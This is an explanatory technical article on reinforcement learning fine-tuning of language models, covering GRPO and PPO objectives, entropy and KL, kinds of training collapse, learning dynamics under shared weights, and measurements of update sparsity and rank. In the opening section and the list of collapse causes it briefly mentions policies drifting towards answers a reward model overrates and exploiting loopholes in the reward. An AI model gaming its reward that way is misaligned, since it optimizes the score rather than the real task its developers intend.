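# Training dynamics and instability in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

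## What happens in one training step

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The model writes answers, a procedure scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The adjusted model then writes the next batch of answers. Developers use the method to make chat models follow instructions and to improve models at mathematics and code. But training is prone to failures in which the model stops improving, settles on a few stock answers, or quickly loses its gains. These failures are hard to understand without knowing how a single step works.

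### Sampling answers and scoring them

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a *policy*, with the symbol $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

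$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the length of the response.

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy answers each prompt, often several times, and each sampled response is called a *rollout*. Each rollout then receives a *reward*, a single number for the whole response.

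In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained to predict what people prefer. The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt $x$, and OpenAI trained a reward model $r$ on every pair in the ranking by minimizing $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. Here $y_w$ is the response the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. The trained reward model could then grade rollouts without human graders.

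Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts a program in the place of the reward model. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for the later stages of training. For school mathematics problems, the Tulu program extracted the final number from the response and compared it with the known answer. A match earned 10 points and anything else earned 0. (The examples below use 1 and 0.)

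A reward model only approximates human judgement, so under heavy optimization a policy can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. A program that compares a numerical answer with the correct one is harder to exploit, but over-optimization can still occur. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, runs that moved further from their starting model typically ended with lower average scores across the wider set of tests. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that a right-or-wrong check gives every correct answer the same reward, so an unusual solution gets no more reward than the one the model always gives.

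### From rewards to a change in the weights

The reward is a number attached to a finished piece of text, and no derivative runs back through the checking program to the weights. Policy-gradient methods get round this by changing the probability of whatever the policy happened to sample. In the form that Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, give for language models, the estimated gradient is

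$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb E}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big(R(x,y)-b_t\big)\right)$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb E}$ is an average over the sampled responses, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in weight space that raises the log probability of that token fastest. $R(x,y)$ is the reward, and the *baseline* $b_t$ is an estimate of the policy's average reward from that point. The difference $R-b_t$ estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better this response did than expected. The optimizer moves the weights a small distance along $\hat g$, which makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

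Subtracting a baseline $b_t$ from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b_t$ depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and the baseline term averages to zero over the tokens the policy samples. The baseline does change how noisy the gradient estimate is. It also lets wrong answers contribute to the gradient, whereas with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, they contribute nothing.

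The main algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which InstructGPT and Tulu 3 both used, trains a separate value model to predict it, and that model is typically about as large as the policy itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

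$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the policy answers a prompt 8 times and 2 of the answers are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Two pushes of 1.73 upwards balance six of 0.58 downwards, so the group as a whole sums to zero. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator gets 0.463 instead, and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.)

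GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If one of the two correct answers contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour along with the rest. It takes many samples for the useful steps to be reinforced more than the useless ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and people disagree about it. Without it, the same group yields +0.75 and −0.25. RLOO, a closely related method, compares each response with the mean of the *other* seven and yields +0.86 and −0.29. Bereket and Leskovec show that dividing by the standard deviation biases the gradient. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the probability that perturbing a gene would have a strong effect in a cell, standard GRPO produced badly overconfident predictions. Its average calibration error was 0.29, against 0.04 or less for PPO, RLOO and GRPO without the division. Accuracy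 was about the same for all of them. That task has random outcomes, so the result doesn't carry over directly to mathematics problems with one fixed answer.

### Using a batch more than once

Generating long responses takes time, so training often makes more than one update from each batch. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement that splits the batch into mini-batches and updates the weights once on each. The first update is *on-policy* because the policy being trained is the same one that generated the responses. From the second mini-batch on, the data is *off-policy* because the weights have changed since the responses were sampled.

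The *importance ratio* measures how far things have moved for a given token:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

with $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for the weights at the time of sampling. If a token had probability 0.20 then and has 0.25 now, its ratio is 1.25. Weighting the advantage by this ratio corrects for the fact that the current policy would have produced the token more or less often than the old one did.

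Nothing in that correction stops the ratio from running away when the optimizer keeps working on the same data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by *clipping*. PPO maximizes

$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\Big(\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big)$$

where $\hat{\mathbb E}_t$ is an average over tokens, $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of the range. A usual value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

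The objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. When a token has a positive advantage and its ratio rises above 1.2, the clipped term is smaller, and because that term is constant, the token's gradient is zero. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.7, for example because of updates on other responses, the unclipped term is smaller and the token's gradient still raises its probability. With a negative advantage, the gradient is zero below 0.8 but still lowers the token's probability above 1.2. Clipping therefore removes a token's gradient only when its ratio has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours, never when it has moved the other way. A token's probability can keep changing even when its own gradient is zero, because updates from other tokens change the shared weights.

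Schulman and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other limit. Language models may depend less on clipping. Jin and colleagues removed it from GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and found no loss of stability, at least when they took few off-policy updates per batch. Clipping also has no effect on the first update, when every ratio equals 1 and the PPO gradient is the plain policy gradient.

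The reward is assigned to the whole response, but the ratio is computed separately for each token. The ratio for the whole response is the product of the token ratios, so small differences compound. If each of a thousand tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the ratio for the response is about 2.7. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, justify the token-by-token version as a first-order approximation to the true objective. The approximation is good when the current policy is close to the one that sampled the response, and it gets worse as the two policies diverge.

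### Entropy, KL divergence and the full GRPO objective

Two further quantities turn up on nearly every training dashboard. The *entropy* of the policy at one position is

$$H=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It measures how spread out the choice is. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one of the four takes 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy drops to 0.17. Training logs usually show the average over all positions in the sampled responses.

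The *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution $p$ has moved from another, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. For the peaked and even distributions from the last paragraph, it is 1.22 in one direction and 2.08 in the other, so a reported KL value is hard to interpret without the order of the two policies.

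In GRPO the KL divergence serves as a leash. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left(\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of token $t$ in response $i$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of the run, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes distance from it. The DeepSeekMath run used $\beta = 0.04$. Some later recipes omit the penalty, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does so to encourage exploration. The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over the tokens in each response, so the +1.73 from the example becomes 0.0173 per token in a 100-token answer and 0.00173 in a 1,000-token answer.

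### Closing the loop

In one step of the DeepSeekMath procedure, the software draws a batch of questions and keeps a copy of the current weights as the old policy. That policy generates 64 answers to each question. A reward model scores the answers, the group formula turns the scores into advantages, and the optimizer updates the weights once. The next step starts with new questions and the updated weights.

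Sampling and updating need different memory layouts and usually run in separate software. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the responses, and a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. After an update, the new weights must be copied to the inference engine. In *Tulu 3*, both engines ran at the same time on different processors, and the trainer always used the second-latest batch of responses, so its data was slightly stale by design. Even with identical weights, the two engines assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this makes nominally on-policy training off-policy.

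The update is similar in form to supervised fine-tuning, which also raises $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, but on answers from a fixed dataset. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows that the simplest policy gradient is the supervised gradient with each response weighted by its reward. But in reinforcement learning the policy generates the responses, which changes how training behaves over time. Supervised training uses a good answer from the dataset on every pass, even if the model gives it a low probability, while a policy can learn from a good answer only when it samples it. An answer with probability 0.01 appears in a group of 8 responses about 7.7% of the time, and an answer with probability 0.001 appears about 0.8% of the time.

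Because the model trains on its own responses, each update affects the data for the next. d'Aliberti and colleagues describe how this plays out when a prompt has several correct solutions. A solution that starts out slightly more likely appears in more rollouts, gets reinforced more, and so becomes more likely still. As a rival solution becomes rare, its expected contribution to the gradient shrinks towards zero, so on-policy training has little chance of bringing it back. Mistakes compound in the same way, because a bad update degrades the responses that the next update learns from, whereas in supervised training the next update still learns from good data.

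### Four things called "collapse"

People who run this kind of training use the word *collapse* for at least four different events. Distinguishing them matters in practice because, as *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) argues, you often can't tell one failure from another by the reward curve alone.

*Entropy collapse* occurs when token entropy falls to near zero early in training. The policy then puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at almost every position.

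In *mode collapse*, the policy's correct answers concentrate on one or a few of the available solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues detect it by measuring a decline in the chance that two correct responses to the same prompt solve it differently. Token entropy isn't enough to detect it, since a model can vary its wording and still solve each problem the same way every time.

A *loss of learning signal* means that the updates stop carrying information, even though the policy may be fine. If all 8 responses in a group are right, or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong response.

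*Training collapse* is a sharp, lasting loss of reward or answer quality during a run. It is a symptom with many possible causes. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) lists poorly tuned settings, badly specified rewards, policies that exploit loopholes in the reward, and numerical differences between the sampling and training engines.

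## Working out how an update changes the model's probabilities

A gradient step moves the weights, but the person running the training cares about the probabilities of the answers. In the simplest case you can work out the change by hand. Suppose a prompt has only a few possible answers, and the model stores one adjustable number, a *logit*, for each of them. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$:

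$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A real language model applies softmax over its whole vocabulary at every token. The toy model ignores tokens and, more importantly, gives each answer a separate weight.

### One update on three answers

Say the policy samples answer $i$. The direction that raises $\log p_i$ fastest raises logit $i$ in proportion to $1-p_i$ and lowers every other logit $k$ in proportion to $p_k$. The update multiplies this direction by the advantage $r_i-\bar r$, where $\bar r=\sum_j p_j r_j$ is the mean reward. To get the expected update, average over all the answers, weighting each by how often the policy samples it. The advantages average to zero, so the downward terms cancel and leave

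$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Here is one update with $\eta=1$ on a prompt with two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The mean reward is 0.8.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10 | 0.531 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.06 | 0.306 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 | 0.164 |

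A and B earned the same reward, yet the odds of A against B rose from 1.67 to 1.73. The update raised A's logit more than B's only because the policy samples A more often.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that when two answers both earn the top reward, the more common one gains on the other at every moment of training, in the limit of very small steps. Their proof tracks $e^{-z_i}$ instead of the logit $z_i$. The difference between the two answers' values of $e^{-z_i}$ stays constant while both values shrink. In the example, if each logit starts at $\log p_i$, the values start at 2 for A and 3.33 for B. By the time A's value has shrunk to 1, B's is 2.33, and the odds of A over B have risen from 1.67 to 2.33. The proof gives the direction of the change but not how far the odds move over many steps.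 By the same formula, the more common of two equally bad answers falls faster, so their probabilities even out.

These results describe the average update. A single sample of B changes the three logits by −0.10, +0.14 and −0.04, so A's probability falls in that update.

### The replicator equation

Many theoretical papers start from a different equation, which biologists and game theorists use for populations whose types multiply according to their fitness:

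$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The right-hand side is the same as before, but it now gives the change in the probability. Each logit rises at the rate $r_i$, with no factor of $p_i$. If two answers have equal rewards, their logits rise equally and the odds between them stay constant. After one unit of time, the three answers above have probabilities of 0.572, 0.343 and 0.084, and the odds of A against B are still 1.67.

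Barzdukas and colleagues show that the replicator equation comes from the *natural gradient*, which measures the length of a step by the change in probabilities instead of the change in logits. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, and this multiplication cancels the factor $p_i$.

Ordinary training doesn't do this multiplication, so the first formula describes it better. Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) use the replicator form in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* and say that it is an idealization that makes the mathematics tractable. The equation has an exact solution, $p_i(t)\propto p_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}$. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ up to normalization, so the flow at time $t$ is exactly at the optimum for $\beta=1/t$. Tan and Hong (2025) use this result in *A Theoretical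 Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*. With right-or-wrong rewards, the probability of every right answer is multiplied by one common factor and that of every wrong answer by another, so the accuracy alone is enough to locate the policy along its path.

Other work gives some support for the replicator form. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds that a PPO-type update takes this form in the continuous-time limit. But the clipped objective in language-model training follows the plain policy gradient at the start of each batch, so I don't think anyone should rely on that result here. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) had to leave the derivative of the softmax out of the update rule to get comparable behaviour from a neural network.

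The two equations also differ in how fast a correct answer gains probability. If a correct answer has probability 0.01 on a prompt where the policy almost always fails, the replicator equation raises its logit at a rate of about 1, and ordinary gradient ascent at about 0.01. The speeds differ late in training too. With two answers, worth 1 and 0, the replicator equation multiplies the odds of the right answer by 2.7 in each unit of time, while under ordinary gradient ascent the odds end up growing linearly, by only about 2 per unit. This contradicts Ahmadi and colleagues, who expect higher-scoring options to gain exponentially under either equation.

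### When answers share weights

In a network, no answer has a private weight. An update on one response changes the probabilities of other responses, including responses to other prompts. Let $c$ be a context (a prompt plus the tokens so far) and $z(c)$ the list of logits the network computes there. Training on another context $c'$ applies some push $g$ to the logits at $c'$, which moves the weights by $\eta\,\nabla_\theta z(c')^{\top}g$. To first order, the logits at $c$ then move by

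$$\Delta z(c)\approx\eta\,K(c,c')\,g,\qquad K(c,c')=\nabla_\theta z(c)\,\nabla_\theta z(c')^{\top}$$

The matrix $K$ is the *neural tangent kernel*. Its entries are large when the logits in the two contexts depend on the same weights in similar ways, and zero when training on one context has no effect on the other. In the three-answer example, $K$ is the identity matrix because each logit is its own weight.

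Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, illustrate the kernel with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, because the network represents the two digits similarly. In analyzing language models, they assume that one example's relative influence on the others stays fairly stable during training.

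Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, carries this over to reinforcement learning. The push at each position of a sampled response is the reward times $(e_y-\pi)$, where $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 at the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, and $\pi$ is the list of current probabilities. Summing over positions and averaging over the policy's own samples gives the change at any other context. Tomihari then splits the kernel in two:

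$$K(c,c')=\underbrace{\langle\phi(c),\phi(c')\rangle\,I}_{\text{representation}}+\underbrace{W\,\nabla\phi(c)\,\nabla\phi(c')^{\top}W^{\top}}_{\text{gradient}}$$

Here $\phi(c)$ is the feature vector that the network computes for a context $c$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $W$ is the final layer, or *classifier*, which turns features into logits. The representation part comes from changes to $W$, and the gradient part comes from changes to everything below it.

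The features point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity between different samples (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.61 in the open model Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, also open. Tomihari proves that when the inner products are never negative, the representation part of a positively rewarded sample pushes up the sampled token more than any other token, in every context. A token rewarded in one answer is therefore pushed up in unrelated answers too. Tomihari concludes that training makes the model more confident, because the policy mostly samples tokens it already favours.

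That last step is weak because a reward that is the same for every response, like a baseline, adds nothing to the expected update. Systematic sharpening has to come from differences in reward, as it does in the three-answer example.

Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO, using rewards from an existing reward model. The distribution over the first token of a response grew more concentrated with each epoch, and the model's responses became more alike in meaning and style. After one epoch, the first-token entropy was 1.52 when training on high-reward data and 2.44 when training on low-reward data. These results fit the theory, but a softmax with no shared features would also concentrate on well-rewarded answers, and none of the experiments varied how similar the features were.

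The classifier also changed faster, relative to its total change, than any other part of the network, so Tomihari tried training it alone first and the whole model afterwards. The first stage barely raised the reward, but across three runs the second stage raised it faster at the start than standard GRPO did. It is unclear why this helps. The features moved about as much as in standard training, and the overall size of the classifier's weights hardly changed. The largest updates in the classifier-only stage were for tokens that mark document structure, such as the end-of-text marker.

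### Pushing down a wrong answer

In the three-answer example, most of A's gain comes from samples of C. Of the +0.10 change in A's logit, A's own samples contribute +0.05, B's contribute −0.03, and C's contribute +0.08. When an update lowers an answer's probability, the softmax distributes the lost probability unevenly among the other answers. A single sample of C changes the logits of A, B and C by +0.40, +0.24 and −0.64. C's probability falls by 0.114, of which A gains 0.105 and B gains 0.009.

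When the policy is more lopsided, penalizing one answer can also lower the probability of another. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and an update with advantage −1 and step size 1 pushes down the third. The new probabilities are about 0.902, 0.088 and 0.010, so the second answer loses about two fifths of its probability. If the second answer was the correct one, penalizing the third has made the policy less likely to answer correctly.

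Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the penalized answer always loses probability and the most likely of the other answers always gains. The rest tend to lose, more so when the distribution is already peaked and when the penalized answer was already unlikely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Ren and Sutherland used the squeezing effect to explain why long DPO runs make even the preferred responses less likely. DPO usually takes its pairs from a fixed dataset, so the rejected response is often one the model would hardly ever write, which is when squeezing is worst.

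On-policy training is partly protected because a policy seldom samples its own unlikely answers. However, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists GRPO among the methods with negative gradients, and GRPO's normalization can make them large. For example, if seven of eight responses are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65, while each right one gets +0.38.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how penalizing incorrect responses affects the correct ones. They took three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, sampled eight responses to each mathematics question, and kept the questions with both right and wrong responses. For each question they reset the model, made a single GRPO update, and recorded the average change in the log probability of the correct responses. The log probability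 barely rose on many questions, and for DeepSeek-1.5B it fell on a sizeable share of them. When they set the negative advantages to zero and repeated the test, the gains were much larger on most of the affected questions.

The wrong responses to those questions were often nearly right: some went wrong only near the end, and others had the right answer in the wrong format. Deng and colleagues trace the damage to the shared features: a penalized token does the most harm when its feature vector resembles those in the correct response and the model's prediction errors at the two positions are similar. This mechanism differs from squeezing, which doesn't need shared weights. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar result for models that call a search tool partway through a response: wrong responses do more harm if they resemble correct ones or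 if the model gave them a low probability.

Wrong answers can still be useful in training. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen-Math-1.5B on positive advantages alone, its average performance was 1.3% lower than with standard GRPO. Reducing the penalty only on the harmful tokens worked better than either approach and improved results on models from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

### Selection among ways of reasoning

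The softmax formula also applies when the options are broad ways of tackling a problem. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, model reasoning in two stages. The policy first picks a reasoning pattern, such as checking each step as it goes or checking everything at the end, and then produces an answer that is right with a probability specific to that pattern. They assume that training changes only how often the policy picks each pattern, not how often each pattern succeeds.

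The assumption came from experiments on number puzzles, long arithmetic and competition mathematics. After training with PPO, the models used the more successful patterns more often. To test a pattern on its own, the researchers had the model complete a response whose beginning followed that pattern. The success rates stayed about the same in some cases, most clearly in the number puzzles, but not in all. Another language model sorted most of the responses into patterns, and the researchers say this sorting needs further validation.

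With fixed success rates $s_i$, the expected update to the logit of pattern $i$ is $\eta\,p_i(s_i-\bar s)$, where $p_i$ is the pattern's probability and $\bar s$ is the policy's overall accuracy. Suppose the best pattern succeeds 90% of the time but has a probability of only 0.05. The second-best succeeds 60% of the time and has a probability of 0.70, and a third succeeds 10% of the time and has the remaining 0.25. Overall accuracy is then 0.49. With $\eta = 1$, the best pattern's logit rises by 0.05 × 0.41, or about 0.02, and the second-best pattern's by 0.70 × 0.11, or about 0.08. The second-best pattern therefore moves further ahead of the best one while average reward increases. Its logit starts to fall only when overall accuracy passes 0.60, its success rate.

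Chen and colleagues call this early phase the *entanglement stage*. If overall accuracy starts above the success rate of every pattern except the best, this stage does not occur, and the probability of not choosing the best pattern falls below any small $\epsilon$ within a time proportional to $1/\epsilon$. If one other pattern has a success rate above the starting accuracy, their upper bound on the length of the stage grows faster than exponentially as the best pattern's starting probability shrinks relative to the others. Training may not take as long as this bound allows, but their simulations and long-arithmetic runs did include slow starts of this kind.

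The replicator equation would not predict the entanglement stage at all. In that equation, each logit rises at the rate $s_i$, so the best pattern's probability grows relative to its rival's from the first step, however rare the best pattern is.

Supervised fine-tuning can avoid the delay. In the model of Chen and colleagues, it moves the pattern frequencies towards those in the example answers, so reinforcement learning can start quickly if the dataset uses the best pattern often enough. In their long-arithmetic experiments, the choice of fine-tuning data determined whether a run converged quickly or had difficulty first. The theory does not cover patterns that the starting model lacks, or improvements in how well a model carries out the patterns it has.

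## Measuring how the weights move

The formulas above give the effect of one update on the probabilities. A whole run consists of hundreds or thousands of updates, with the weights saved at various steps as checkpoints. Researchers have used these checkpoints to measure four things: the share of weights that changed, the rank and spectrum of the change, its angle to the main directions of the original weights, and the straightness of the path. Reinforcement learning looks different from supervised fine-tuning on most of these measures, though rounding accounts for part of the difference.

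### The share of weights that change

*Update sparsity* is the share of weights that a run leaves unchanged. For $n$ weights with values $\theta^0_i$ before training and $\theta^1_i$ after it,

$$\text{sparsity}=1-\frac1n\,\#\{i:\ |\theta^1_i-\theta^0_i|>\tau\}$$

where $\#$ counts the weights that meet the condition and $\tau$ is a tolerance. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, used $\tau=10^{-5}$ on ten published models. Nine of them had kept more than 70% of their weights. The tenth, DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model, had kept 68.5%. Supervised fine-tuning had left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

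Six of the ten models came from off-policy methods such as DPO. The four on-policy models kept between 68.5% and 86.0% of their weights unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for over 8,000 steps, had the highest figure. The changes were spread evenly across the layers, except that the normalization parameters hardly changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the other weights mattered by repeating two runs with everything frozen except the weights that had changed the first time. One run used DPO and the other used PRIME, an on-policy method that also rewards intermediate steps. The restricted runs scored slightly higher on average than the originals (41.9 against 40.3, and 72.2 against 69.8). Between 90% and 94% of the final weights matched to within $10^{-5}$, and all of them matched to within $10^{-4}$. The looser match is weak evidence because, at the learning rate they used,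 a weight needs about 200 steps in one direction to move by $10^{-4}$, so many untrained weights might also pass. The method doesn't save any computation yet, because you need the full run to know which weights to freeze.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that is already likely under the policy. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO without a prior supervised stage left only about 7% unchanged. The KL penalty made little difference, since GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

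### What low precision hides

These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. At a typical learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the AdamW optimizer moves a weight by roughly $10^{-6}$ per step, so the weight needs about 60 steps in one direction before its stored value changes. If the direction varies randomly, the net movement after 1,000 steps is about 0.00003, and the stored value probably stays the same. The training software usually accumulates these small updates at higher precision, but they don't appear in the published file.

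Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *The Path Not Taken*. When they increased the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite a finding by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity mostly disappears when the weights are stored in float32.

The fixed tolerance also hides changes to small weights. Below a magnitude of about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than $10^{-5}$ apart, so a stored weight can change and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead call a weight unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.1% of its size, which in bfloat16 amounts to checking that the stored bits are identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

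Two reinforcement learning checkpoints have been measured under both definitions. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the $10^{-5}$ tolerance and reports sparsities of 77.4% for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a mathematics model, and 70.3% for DeepCoder-1.5B. Zhu and colleagues report 53.8% and 45.5% under the other definition, so the choice of definition alone changes the measured sparsity by more than 20 percentage points.

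The gap between the two kinds of training remains after the correction, but there are exceptions. Wu and colleagues list one supervised model that kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged and one reinforcement learning model that kept only 46.5%. Published checkpoints also differ in learning rate and length of training, which both affect the count.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation because separate runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. Between pairs of runs, 55% to 60% of the weights in a middle layer that changed in either run changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar overlap between runs that differed only in their random seed. But in every run, rounding is less likely to erase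 a change to a small weight than to a large one, so it also produces some overlap. A fairer baseline would compare weights of similar size.

### Full rank with few useful directions

Let $\Delta W$ be the change in one weight matrix over a run. The singular value decomposition splits it into simple pieces:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$$

Each piece maps the part of the input along $v_i$ to the output direction $u_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. The *rank* is the number of pieces with $\sigma_i$ above zero, and the *spectrum* is the list of $\sigma_i$ values from largest to smallest. In four models, Mukherjee and colleagues found average ranks between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum.

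A change can be both sparse and full rank. If training alters every diagonal entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and nothing else, it changes 0.1% of the entries, but the change has rank 1,000. Rank also counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small. Even if a change were exactly rank one, rounding the updated weights to bfloat16 would usually add enough small errors to make it full rank.

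The spectrum is more informative. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found one large strength followed by a long, slowly falling tail in almost every linear layer. The tail held most of the change's total squared size. If a change has one strength of 10 and 999 strengths of 1, for example, its rank is 1,000 and the first piece accounts for only 9% of the squared size. Yet the change alters the output ten times as much for an input along $v_1$ as for an input of the same length along any other $v_i$. If training pushes consistently in that direction and scatters noise over the rest, most of the useful change could be in the first piece.

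Ye and colleagues tested this on a number-puzzle task with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Every 10 steps of GRPO, they replaced the accumulated change in each matrix with its rank-one part and continued training. Test accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO, but training reward was clearly lower. They conclude that the discarded part mostly fits the training data. They also cite an earlier study that found keeping only the rank-one part at the end of training preserves nearly all of the gain in reasoning.

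The rank-one part is too small to have much effect on its own, so the method scales it up to the size of the whole change, which in the example above means multiplying it by 3.3. The edited model therefore moves further along the leading direction than training moved it.

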